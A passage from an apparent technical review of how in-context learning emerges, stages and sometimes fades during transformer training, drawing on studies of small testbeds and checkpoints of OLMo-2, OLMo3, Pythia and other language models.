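A single task can have stages of its own. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small transformers on several interleaved series of vectors. Within a series, each vector of five numbers comes from the one before it by

xᵢ₊₁ = U xᵢ

where U is a random matrix that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Each series has its own U, which the model has to infer from the prompt. Labels show which series comes next, and they change from one training sequence to another. A short sequence could look like this:

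```
A: p1 p2 p3   B: q1 q2 q3   A: ?
```

The correct continuation is p4, which the model can tell only from the label A. Once p4 is visible, the model can predict p5 without the label, because p4 fits series A but not series B.

The main model, with 2.4 million weights, learned these two steps at different times. It learned to continue a resumed series fairly early. Its first prediction after the label stayed poor for much longer, then improved abruptly after about 15 million training sequences if the prompt contained one earlier series, and after about 25 million if it contained five. Its predictions for the first series in a sequence, the task closest to an ordinary regression testbed, improved gradually throughout training, so not all in-context learning is abrupt, even in small models.

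Daniels and colleagues changed the prompts to check what the model was using. When they replaced the final label with another series' label, the first prediction became much worse, but later ones hardly changed. They also made every series resume at the same vector. The error on the second prediction then rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1, because that vector no longer identified the series, although the label still did.

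They then removed as many of the model's internal connections as they could while keeping one of the two predictions accurate. Of 32,936 connections, 200 were enough for the first prediction and 40 for the second, and the two sets did not overlap. This is good evidence for separate mechanisms, though it comes from one arrangement of the series and an earlier training run. The separation is also incomplete, because late in training a label that had not appeared before made the later predictions worse too.

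To see whether language models show the same gap, Daniels and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model from Ai2. Each prompt had two Spanish sentences with English translations and a third sentence to translate. When the prompt labeled the languages arbitrarily as "X" and "Y", accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped at around training step 50,000, while accuracy on the second token was higher and rose more gradually. With the labels "Spanish" and "English", the gap disappeared, so the early checkpoints could begin a translation but could not infer from two examples that they should.

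This matches the testbed's prediction about behaviour. It does not show that OLMo-2 has two separate mechanisms, because Daniels and colleagues did not look for them inside the model. The second token may be easier to predict because the first English word already reveals the output language. The study used only 100 sentences and one translation task.

### Copying, withholding and matching

Gao and Gao used OLMo-2 checkpoints to find when the parts of their lookup appear. Half of their prompts had two labels that each occurred twice, and half had four labels that each occurred once. They measured three abilities: copying a repeated label, withholding a label when none repeats, and matching the query to a sentence of the same class.

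| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Present at 21 billion tokens | Present at 42 billion tokens |
| Withholding | Appears between 315 and 839 billion | Present at 42 billion |
| Matching by class | Never appears | Appears by 630 billion |

They conclude that copying comes first, withholding second and matching last. This is plausible, but neither model shows the whole sequence. The smaller one never learns to match, and the larger one can already copy and withhold at its first checkpoint. Each result also comes from only 30 prompts per checkpoint. After training on 630 billion tokens, the larger model was right on 67% of the prompts without repeated labels.

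The small transformers did not have to follow this order. They learned to match by class without any withholding unless the training data penalised needless copying.

### Copying a word form or building a new one

*From Copying to Composition* follows a longer sequence of stages, using a task in which copying and applying a rule give different answers. A prompt could look like this (the words are invented):

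```
small lom = lom-et
big tiv = tiv-os
one rab = rab-im
many sof = sof-ud
small one pim = pim-et-im
small many jat = jat-et-ud
big one ked = ked-os-im
big many nup =
```

The right answer is "nup-os-ud", which combines the endings for "big" and "many". Copying the endings from the nearest example, "big one", gives "nup-os-im". The words, endings and missing combination change with every prompt, so a model cannot memorise the answer.

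The researchers compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 pretrained models. The copied form received at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability in six models, at most 30% in eight, and between those figures in the other three. Size does not explain the split. Pythia-12B gave the copied form 80%, while Qwen3-1.7B gave it 9%. When the models wrote answers freely, the six that favoured copying produced the right form on at most 5% of prompts, compared with 30% to 93% for the eight that favoured the rule.

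To find out what determined the answer, the researchers stopped the final position from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. They measured the change in the margin, the log-probability of the right form minus that of the copied one. Their main measure is

D = |change from blocking the nearest example's ending| − |change from blocking the requested value|

averaged over prompts. In the example, the nearest example's ending is "im" and the requested value is the word "many" in the query. A positive D means that the nearest example has more control over the answer, and a negative D means that the query does. D was +2.4 in Pythia-2.8B, where blocking the nearest ending was enough to make the right form more probable than the copied one. In Qwen3-8B it was −9.5.

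However, models that copy do use the query. The researchers replaced a model's internal state at the requested value with the state from a prompt that requested the other value. The Pythia models then output the new target 59% to 69% of the time if it already appeared in the prompt, but at most 8% of the time if it did not. Qwen3-8B output it 91% of the time in the second case. The Pythia models therefore mainly lacked the ability to build combinations that were not in the prompt.

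Suppressing copying did not give the model that ability. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia-2.8B with outputs from other prompts, the model chose the right final ending 49% of the time when given the rest of the word, up from 18%. But it wrote the whole word correctly on only 11% of prompts, up from 5%.

### From control by the query to writing the answer

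Checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B show when each part of the task develops. Except for the change of control, the dates come from curves fitted to the results:

| Milestone in OLMo-2 7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word correctly on 85% of prompts | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for "small" or "big" 70% of the time | 76 billion |
| Writes half of the combinations shown in the prompt correctly | 224 billion |
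| Gives the right ending for "one" or "many" 70% of the time | 338 billion |
| The query overtakes the nearest example | Between 336 and 630 billion |
| Ranks the missing form first of four more often than chance (25%) | About 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing form freely on 15% of prompts | About 3.6 trillion |

OLMo-2 7B took roughly 6 to 11 times as many tokens to reach free writing as it took for control to change. On new prompts, control changed in the same interval, but accuracy rose above chance at about 1.8 trillion tokens.

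The long gap between control and accuracy depends partly on how the researchers measured accuracy. By 630 billion tokens, the right form was about as probable as the copied one, but it ranked first on fewer than 25% of prompts because it also had to be more probable than two other combinations. But in OLMo-3-7B and Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, the query gained control well before the right form became more probable than the copied one.

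### Other models and other symbols

The researchers also tested the final models from sixteen other training series. Only four ranked the missing form first on at least half of the prompts: Marin-8B, Comma, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo-3-7B. Apertus-8B did so on 42%, and the other eleven scored below chance.

They followed six of these series and eleven others, including OLMo-2 7B, through their checkpoints. Seven of the 17 ended with above-chance accuracy. In all seven, the query first overtook the nearest example at or before the first checkpoint with above-chance accuracy. The query did not gain lasting control in any of the other ten.

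The evidence for a fixed order is weaker than this suggests. Only OLMo-2 7B, OLMo-3-7B and Comma met all six of the researchers' criteria, and Ai2 developed both OLMo models. Marin-8B had passed both points before its first public checkpoint. In an older OLMo model, accuracy passed chance at about 1.6 trillion tokens, but the balance stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion.

The order also changed when short codes replaced the made-up words. With the codes, OLMo-2 7B wrote missing combinations at about 131 billion tokens and passed chance at 143 billion. By 168 billion tokens, the query had overtaken the nearest example. The model did not reliably write the combinations shown in the prompt until 815 billion. The order therefore depends on the form of the task as well as on the model.

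### Direct training gives a different order

Synthetic testbeds train a model directly on the task of interest. To see how this affects the order of the stages, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on made-up-word prompts. They had predicted that the query would gain control at least 250 steps before accuracy rose. Instead, accuracy passed chance at step 10 or 20, the query gained control at step 20, and accuracy exceeded 90% by step 50. The query's influence grew while the nearest example's influence was still strong.

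Even in a pretrained model, training directly on a task can compress or reorder stages of learning that are spread over trillions of tokens when a model trains on ordinary text. The stages seen in a testbed may therefore differ from those in ordinary pretraining.

SmolLM2-1.7B also learned the task quickly when the task was mixed into ordinary text. When synthetic documents that define and use word endings made up 3% of its further training, the model wrote the missing form on 56% of prompts after 50 million tokens and on 99% after a billion. With ordinary text alone, it stayed at about 1%. Real passages that define a term and later use it did not help either.

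The gain was narrow. In the smaller SmolLM2-360M, it extended to versions of the same task with codes or Quechua nouns. But when the researchers trained small add-on modules for five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, none showed a general improvement on other tests of combining rules. OLMo-2 7B lost 17 to 22 percentage points on SCAN, a test of turning commands into sequences of actions.

Another kind of exercise had the opposite effect. The researchers rewrote real documents as questions that the model could answer only from a definition in the text. After training on these, SmolLM2-1.7B was 17.6 points more accurate at sorting questions with made-up labels, although the exercises did not include the dataset used for this test. Its performance on made-up words did not change. Following new labels and combining endings are evidently separate abilities, at least in this model.

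### How far order and abruptness carry over

Three of these studies used OLMo-2 7B, so their results fit on one timeline. Step 50,000 corresponds to about 210 billion tokens:

| Training tokens | What OLMo-2 7B can do | Study |
|---|---|---|
| By 42 billion | Copy a repeated label, and withhold one when none repeats | Gao and Gao |
| About 210 billion | Start a translation after examples with arbitrary labels | Daniels and colleagues |
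| By 630 billion | Match a label to a class of sentence | Gao and Gao |
| About 1.5 trillion | Choose an unseen combination of endings more often than chance | *From Copying to Composition* |
| About 3.6 trillion | Write that combination on 15% of prompts | *From Copying to Composition* |

The tasks and thresholds differ, so the exact distances between rows mean little, but in-context learning in this model clearly does not develop all at once.

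Sudden learning transfers best for literal copying, where both small and large models change abruptly as induction heads form. The translation result suggests that sudden learning can also occur when a model learns to identify a task from arbitrary labels. OLMo-2 7B improved much more slowly at building new word forms, from 25% accuracy at about 1.5 trillion tokens to 53% at 3.9 trillion, whereas the fine-tuned Pythia model went from chance to over 90% in fewer than 50 steps. Some of the suddenness in testbeds may therefore come from training on one task in every example.

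Small models and pretrained language models learn abilities in the same order when one ability depends on another, or when the prompt makes one step easier than the next. Daniels and colleagues' testbed correctly predicted that a language model would be able to continue a task before it could reliably start one. In other cases, the order seen in a small model is a hypothesis to test on a language model's checkpoints, because changing the symbols or the training data can change the order. Small models can also lose in-context learning after acquiring it, as training continues.

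## Whether in-context learning fades with longer training

OLMo-2 7B was still gaining in-context abilities after three trillion tokens. By contrast, small transformers trained on artificial data sometimes learn to use the prompt, then gradually stop using it while their training loss keeps falling, a pattern known as transience. If this happened in language pretraining, training a model for longer could make it worse at learning from examples, and developers would not be able to tell from the loss.

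### The rise and fall in small models

Chan, Santoro and colleagues stopped their character-labelling experiments after about 500,000 training steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). Their standard model had 12 layers and was trained on 1,600 character classes with 20 drawings each. Three of the eight labelled drawings in every prompt came from the query's class, so the model could always solve the task either from the prompt or from memory.

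Both strategies give the same answer on training sequences, so the researchers told them apart with the in-context and in-weights tests of Chan, Santoro and colleagues and, in some runs, with flipped labels. Suppose character X had the label 23 in training and character Y had 24:

| Test, with X as the query | Pairs in the prompt | Answer from the prompt | Answer from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
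| Training sequence | X 23, Y 24 | 23 | 23 |
| In-context test | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | No help, since only 0 and 1 count |
| In-weights test | Other characters only | None | 23 |
| Flipped test | X 24, Y 23 | 24 | 23 |

Accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased. The model labelled training sequences perfectly, and its loss kept going down. Repeated sequences cannot explain the change, because about 10²⁷ different sequences were possible. But there were only 32,000 drawings, so each one served as the query about 50,000 times in a full-length run.

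Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. Making it wider or adding classes raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline, and a moderately skewed class distribution delayed both the peak and the decline. When Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token vectors from LLaMA, in-context learning faded in every case where it had appeared. These inputs are closer to language, but the task was still labelling.

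The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss + λ · Σ w²

The sum runs over the model's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a moderate λ, in-context learning lasted throughout training, and in-weights learning faded instead. This suggests that the in-context solution needs smaller weights. With λ above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again and in-weights learning never developed.

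Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning and memorisation compete for space in the residual stream. In-context learning faded more slowly in wider models. Extra width helped models that had to memorise, but did not consistently help models trained on data that only in-context learning could solve, so the slower fading probably came from reduced competition. Penalising only the weights of the MLPs, where earlier research locates memorised information, also reduced fading, whereas penalising only the attention weights did not.

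### A slower strategy that fits better

In-context learning could fade if it competes with memorising, and memorising takes longer to learn but eventually fits the training data better. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this competition in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, using two-layer transformers trained on a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. They described each model as a mixture of four algorithms, which differ in whether they count single symbols or pairs of symbols, and in whether they use the counts directly or to retrieve the most similar training chains.

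With 64 chains, direct pair counting suddenly took over, and the model became much better at predicting new chains. After about 1,000 steps, the model began to shift back towards retrieval, which fits the training chains better but does poorly on new ones. Park and colleagues fitted the mixture using only the training chains, yet the fitted mixture correctly predicted the decline on new chains. They could also reconstruct the training chains' transition tables from MLP neurons after the model returned to retrieval, but not while it was counting pairs.

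A wider model did not preserve in-context learning here. When the model was four times as wide, direct pair counting needed sixteen times as many chains, apparently because the extra weights made memorising easier. In the character task, greater width had slowed the fading. Extra capacity can therefore favour either memorising or in-context learning.

Fading does not require the loss of an induction head, since Wurgaft and colleagues found fading in their urn task, where a one-layer transformer never forms such a head. Fading may not even require separate circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, analysed kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to its training examples and cannot learn new internal features. They used noisy linear problems drawn from a fixed list of tasks, like those of Raventós and colleagues.

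Turnbull and Simon's theory predicts that, as training data grows, error on the training tasks falls steadily while error on new tasks falls and then rises. This happens because kernel regression learns the simple parts of the memorising solution first. The polynomial terms of that solution up to third degree are together close to ridge regression, which works on any task. The higher-degree terms pull predictions towards the training tasks. Experiments with up to 50,000 training sequences agreed with the theory. They also delayed memorising in transformers by removing the higher-order statistics of the training tasks without changing the number of tasks.

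These explanations apply when memorising gives a lower training loss. In the 2023 character task, copying from the prompt could already solve every training sequence, so it is less obvious why a model would stop copying.

### Cooperation followed by competition

A later paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the fading in two-layer attention-only transformers and found that the model still uses the prompt to some extent afterwards. Each prompt had two labelled characters and a query from one of the two classes.

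The researchers added a test in which the correct label appears in the prompt but next to the wrong character. By the end of training, the model got 98.7% of these right, where guessing between the two labels would give 50%. But it was barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt. The model had memorized which label belongs to each character, and it answered by finding that label in the prompt and copying it. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

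To see what had changed inside the model, they combined layers from different checkpoints. Replacing the second layer with its final version hardly affected behaviour at any checkpoint after the initial plateau, but keeping the first layer from an earlier checkpoint preserved that checkpoint's behaviour. The second layer finds a label and copies it under both strategies. In the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token, as induction requires, began attending to the current token instead.

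Because the two strategies share a second layer, learning one can help a model learn the other. When the labels changed with every prompt, so that only in-context learning worked, a new model learned very slowly. It learned quickly if Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a model that had already stopped learning in context. But once the memory-based strategy had fully formed, in-context learning did not appear, even on data that normally produces it.

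They captured this in a small mathematical model, which extends the product model of sudden learning. With single numbers in place of their vectors, the loss is

[(1 − abc)² + μ] · (1 − dbc)² + α · a²d²

Here b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first-layer step that in-context learning needs, and d for the one the memory-based strategy needs. The last term raises the loss when a and d are both present. With μ and α at 0.1, the loss is 0.1 when a, b and c are 1 and d is 0, and zero when b, c and d are 1 and a is 0. In the simulations, d is a longer vector and so takes longer to learn. In-context learning therefore develops first, building up b and c, and then d replaces a.

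If μ is zero, neither strategy has a final advantage and the one learned faster should last. Singh and colleagues reasoned that memory had an advantage because the prompt showed a different drawing of the query's character, which is harder to match than an identical one. When they put the identical drawing in the prompt, in-context learning persisted, and it showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model either. In text, a repeated token has the same input vector each time it appears. If the result carries over, literal copying should last longer than matching sentences with similar meanings.

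### Runs without fading

*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the one that designed the character task, explains the outcome with a theory in which a model has one predictor that uses its weights and another that uses the prompt. For each input, the model learns to rely on whichever is more accurate.

The memory-based predictor improves each time it sees an input. After n examples with C possible labels, its loss exceeds the best possible loss by roughly

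(C − 1)/2 · (ln n)/n

With ten labels, the loss when predicting from memory is about 0.21 nats after 100 examples of an input and 0.03 after 1,000. The prompt-based predictor's loss has a lower limit because its attention always gives some weight to irrelevant examples. With eight examples in the prompt, half of them irrelevant, and the settings Chan and colleagues use to illustrate the theory, that limit is about 0.13 nats. The model should therefore switch to memory somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples of an input. Common inputs reach that point first, which is consistent with the character task, where training on skewed data produced both strategies.

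In their experiments with artificial data, in-context learning did last longer for rare classes, and it never faded when the inputs were noisy enough to make memorising difficult. When the prompt always contained a relevant example and the task could be solved by either memorisation or in-context learning, in-context learning had not faded after millions of steps on simple artificial data, but it weakened without disappearing on handwritten characters.

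The theory does not settle these cases, because Chan and colleagues could not measure which strategy would eventually be more accurate. It also conflicts with one of the results. With very noisy characters, the ordinary transformer lost in-context learning as its training set grew, even though a model trained to memorise never became more accurate than one trained to use the prompt. In-context learning thus often fades in small models, but whether it does depends on details of the task in ways that researchers cannot yet fully predict.

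### Memorised facts and unfamiliar tokens

Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion weights, to memorise the home cities of eight people. They then told it in the prompt that each person lived in "Kjheergg", an invented city, and asked where the person lived. The original model always answered "Kjheergg". The fine-tuned model did so for four people, but gave the memorised city for two and a garbled name for the other two. Memorising a fact can therefore make a language model less likely to follow a prompt that contradicts it. But fine-tuning on eight facts is very different from prolonged pretraining, and the experiment did not test whether the model became worse at learning new tasks.

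Checkpoints provide more direct evidence. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied the MultiBERTs, which are masked language models. These models learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token.

The researchers took sentences like "The dog is happy" and replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors, so only position indicated which was which. Early in the models' training, a probe trained on their middle layers could tell the two apart, but by the end it did no better than chance. When they swapped the words, as in "The happy is dog", the models' internal states increasingly reflected each word's usual part of speech instead of its position. These tests measure how a model represents words in a sentence, not whether it learns from demonstrations.

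Anand and colleagues found a similar decline in Pythia-1.4B, which does predict the next token. The model had to complete arguments of this form:

```
All X are Y.
All Y are Z.
Therefore, all X are
```

The model's preference for Z over Y became nearly perfect when X, Y and Z were ordinary letters. But when a vector the model had never seen replaced X, accuracy rose early in training and later fell below chance. In-context learning therefore declined in a model trained on text, but only for unfamiliar tokens. The decline may have happened because later layers adapted to the vectors of known tokens, rather than because memorised answers displaced learning from the prompt.

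As a remedy, they reset all the model's token vectors at regular intervals during training, such as every 1,000 steps, so that the model cannot rely on them. This "active forgetting" preserved small models' ability to handle unfamiliar tokens but stopped them from memorising useful information about words. "Temporary forgetting" stops the resets after an initial period, and with it the small models could both handle unfamiliar tokens and memorise that information. L2 regularisation did not solve this problem.

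One method for models that have already finished pretraining replaces about 10% of the tokens with random vectors at each step of fine-tuning and leaves the stored vectors unchanged. After 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, GPT-2 Large's accuracy on arguments with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%. Its accuracy with letters barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce this gain. Forgetting during large-scale pretraining has not been tried.

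### Sudden switches in OLMo3 and Apertus

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tracked larger models over trillions of tokens. They tested checkpoints of OLMo3, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. Five of their six evaluations set a tempting wrong answer against the right one, while the sixth, on facts about an unnamed person, has no predefined wrong answer:

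| Evaluation | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | The label's usual meaning | The meaning used in the prompt |
| Repeated answers | The answer all the demonstrations share | The answer to the new question |
| Successive answers | The next item in the series of answers | The answer to the new question |
| Surprising claims | What sounds true | What is true |
| Trick questions, without demonstrations | The intuitive answer | The answer that takes some reasoning |
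| Facts about an unnamed person | None defined | Further facts that require identifying the person |

A successive-answer prompt could look like this, although the real ones had 32 demonstrations:

```
8 - 7 = 1
1 + 1 = 2
192 - 189 = 3
68 - 60 =
```

In one example question, the right answer is 8, but the preceding answers suggest 4. OLMo3-32B answered 81% of such questions correctly after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. It switched to the wrong pattern and back within about 40 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues found similar switches in the other evaluations and in Apertus.

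They checked several simpler explanations:

- **General noise:** accuracy was stable on ten ordinary datasets, covering sentiment, topics, maths problems and general knowledge.
- **The scoring method:** the switches also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, not just in accuracy.
- **Unstable training steps:** one more training step hardly changed the answers, even with a large learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching but did not stop it.

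The single-step test rules out random jumps from one step to the next, but not a slower drift over the many steps it takes to train on 20 billion tokens.

Larger models gave the right answer more often. OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% on a letter-counting task throughout pretraining, while OLMo3-32B often succeeded but sometimes switched back. But at equal amounts of computation, the larger models had no advantage. Models also did not switch on every task at once. Across checkpoints, accuracy with flipped labels on two sets of film reviews correlated at only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic tasks was near zero.

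Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which kind dominates. To test this, they continued training an OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three selections of its original data. With a random selection, the model kept switching between the right answer and the pattern on the successive-answer task. With data that had favoured the right answer during the original run, it settled on the right answer, and with data that had favoured the pattern, it settled on the pattern. This is good evidence that data can control the switching, although the experiment covers only one task and one starting checkpoint.

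### One-way decline and repeated switching

The small models led researchers to expect something different from what happened in OLMo3 and Apertus:

| | Fading in small models | Switching in OLMo3 and Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | In-context learning rises, then declines | Accuracy falls and recovers repeatedly |
| Speed of decline | Usually gradual | Sometimes within 20 billion tokens |
| What replaces the right strategy | Memorised labels | Memorised meanings with flipped labels, but patterns in the prompt with repeated or successive answers |

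The flipped-label evaluation is the closest match to the small-model tests, since its prompts also contradict what the model learned in training. A model that continues the series "1, 2, 3" is still using its context, though wrongly, so the swing from 81% to 0% is not a case of in-weights learning replacing in-context learning.

In-context learning could fade even if scores on ordinary datasets stay stable, as happened in the small models, which stayed accurate on their training sequences. The flipped-label results are more informative. Wen and colleagues report that models tend to generalise more often with more training, the opposite of a steady decline. Their evidence does not show that this trend will continue indefinitely.

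Competition for capacity could produce both patterns. If one strategy has a lasting advantage, it should gradually replace the other. If the two are almost equally useful, small differences in recent data could repeatedly change which one dominates. In Singh and colleagues' mathematical model, the advantage μ would then keep changing instead of staying fixed.

OLMo3-32B recovered quickly, so it probably still had the components for the right strategy at 2.19 trillion tokens and had temporarily stopped relying on them. A mechanism that selects between two working predictors, as in the theory of Chan and colleagues, explains this more easily than one circuit overwriting another. In the two-layer models, by contrast, in-context learning did not return once the memory-based strategy had fully formed.

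The capacity explanation is also incomplete. The OLMo3 checkpoints were trained on randomly shuffled data, so any two stretches of 20 billion tokens should contain nearly the same mix. Such small differences could reverse the balance between strategies only if that balance were very delicate. Nobody has yet traced the circuits inside OLMo3 before and after a switch, so competition for capacity is a plausible but unestablished common cause.

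### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would add a task to ordinary pretraining text that a large model could solve either from its weights or from the prompt. For example, the added documents could define an invented word before using it, and the word could keep the same meaning throughout training. Some words should appear a few times and others many thousands of times, because fading in the small models depended on how often each item appeared in training. Even a few trillion tokens of ordinary text may repeat most facts too rarely to cause fading.

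The researchers would need frequent checkpoints, ideally every few billion tokens, since a sparse series could make repeated switching look like a single decline. At each checkpoint, they would test the invented words with their usual meanings, with swapped meanings and without definitions, and would also test new words. One-way fading would show up as a lasting drop in accuracy on swapped meanings, starting with the most frequent words, while accuracy on the usual meanings stayed high. If accuracy on new words also dropped, that would show that the model was losing the ability to learn from context, not just relying more on memorized meanings.

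Finding the cause would require several runs that differ only in model width, regularisation or the order of the data. If capacity is the cause, wider models should show less fading or switching, provided that the total amount to memorise stays the same. If recent data is the cause, changing the data order should change when the switches happen. Copying internal states or whole layers between checkpoints from before and after a drop would show whether the model had lost the in-context circuit or only stopped using it.

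## Testbeds between toy tasks and full pretraining

Planting a controlled task in ordinary pretraining text is one of several designs that lie between a regression testbed and a full language model. Each makes part of the setup more realistic and gives up some control in return:

| Design | What becomes realistic | What the researcher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial documents with hidden topics | The model learns from documents, not from prompts | Direct training on the task being tested |
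| Artificial task in a pretrained model's prompt | The model, and the meanings it attaches to words | Control over training |
| Artificial material planted in a real pretraining run | The training process and nearly all the data | Control over the rest of the text, and a separate run for each question |
| Small controlled runs paired with public checkpoints | The size of the models in the second half of the study | The ability to intervene in the large models |

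Other testbeds between toy tasks and full pretraining include Wibisono and Wang's sentences without demonstrations, the small transformers that Gao and Gao trained to match a circuit in Qwen, and the word-ending documents in *From Copying to Composition*.

### Documents with a hidden topic

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* uses a made-up language, GINC, to test whether in-context learning can arise from documents that contain no prompts. Each document has one hidden topic, which the model has to infer to predict the text well. In natural language, a comparable document is a biography, which typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then asks about Marie Curie, breaks this order by jumping from each nationality to a new name. The prompt still points to the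 same topic, and a model that identifies it can answer "Polish".

Xie and colleagues, who designed GINC, describe this as Bayesian inference. The model's prediction is an average over topics θ:

p(output | prompt) = Σ_θ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt)

Suppose two topics are equally likely at first, and each demonstration is twice as probable under the right topic as under the wrong one. After five demonstrations, the odds in favour of the right topic are 32 to 1, so its predictions dominate the average.

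The jumps between demonstrations complicate this, because they are improbable under any topic and may point to the wrong one. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction becomes optimal with enough demonstrations if, for every wrong topic θ,

Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here k is the number of tokens in a demonstration, and KLⱼ measures how strongly the j-th token favours the correct topic θ* on average. The terms on the right-hand side limit how much misleading evidence the jumps can add. If each token contributed 0.3 nats and the right-hand side were 2 (invented values), demonstrations of ten tokens would meet the condition but those of five would not. Most of a demonstration's tokens belong to its input, so it can help identify the topic even if its label is uninformative. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that randomly labelled demonstrations still help.

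For their experiments, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents from five topics, about 10 million tokens in all. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations. These are the results for a vocabulary of 50 symbols and 64 demonstrations of ten tokens:

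| Model | Weights | Loss on new documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The hidden topics were essential for extra demonstrations to help. Extra demonstrations did not help when all the training documents shared one topic or when the training sequences were random, even though the random sequences contained every possible pair of neighbouring symbols.

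GINC also reproduces some oddities of GPT-3. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and in some settings the model did better with no demonstrations than with a few. Other results are less convincing as evidence about language models. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models can be better at in-context learning even when their loss is no lower, but the margins of error for 12 and 16 layers overlap, and with 150 symbols the 12-layer model scored slightly higher. Transformers have replaced LSTMs in language modelling, but on GINC the LSTM beat transformers four times its size, perhaps because LSTMs resemble the hidden Markov models that generated the data.

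The most important limit is that in-context learning failed when the prompts came from topics outside the five in training. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* reports a similar failure when the prompt did not match the topic. The GINC proof also assumes that the prompt's topic occurs in training and that the model fits the training data perfectly. GINC therefore shows how ordinary documents can teach a model to recognise a known task, but it does not explain success on tasks that seem new, such as Kossen and colleagues' test with private messages.

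### Familiar words with new neighbours

Researchers can also leave pretraining alone and put the artificial part in the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed everyday words at random on a grid and generated a walk that moved from each word to a neighbouring one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the walk. A small version could look like this, with the grid above and the prompt below:

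```
apple  bird  car
sand   math  milk

apple bird math sand apple bird car milk
```

The next word has to be "car" or "math", the neighbours of "milk" on the grid. During training, the model learned all these words but could not have learned their positions on this grid.

With a longer walk, Llama gave more of its probability to valid neighbours. To see whether its internal states changed too, Park and colleagues averaged the vectors for each word over the latest 50 tokens and calculated a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

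E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The vectors formed a recognisable grid when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most.

The energy would also be zero if every word had the same vector, but the plots show that the words stayed distinct. In another test, with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but had moved to their assigned positions on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26.

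The result was different when Park and colleagues used words that already have a strong order, placing the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The two main directions in Llama's states kept the usual weekly order, while the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth, so a language model can represent old and new meanings at the same time. The model's predictions still followed the scrambled ring once the prompt was long enough.

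Simple copying could also produce valid neighbours, since any word that has followed "milk" before is a correct answer. As a baseline, Park and colleagues calculated how likely a particular one of n words is to have appeared after l steps, treating the steps as random draws:

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For 50 words, this baseline gives 64% accuracy after 50 steps and 87% after 100. Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then much faster, and a version of the baseline that requires two appearances did not fit either. These comparisons rule out copying that works perfectly after one or two appearances, but induction heads that copy less reliably could still account for part of the improvement.

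Park and colleagues suggest that the model carries out an implicit optimisation, as others have proposed for regression. But the falling energy is weak evidence for gradient descent, because it describes the result of a computation and reveals little about its steps. Altering Llama's states along the main directions affected its predictions, which is some evidence that it uses the grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports the same reorganisation in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2 13B, but finds that the models often could not use the new representations flexibly. In some cases the structure appeared early and then degraded.

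### Several experiments in one training run

Neither of these designs changes what a real language model learns in pretraining. Doing so is expensive because each question normally needs its own pretraining run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, combined ten experiments in a single run. They trained a version of OLMo-2 with 1.5 billion weights from scratch on 210 billion tokens, changing only 1.8% of the tokens, and repeated this at three other sizes between 179 million and 2.7 billion weights.

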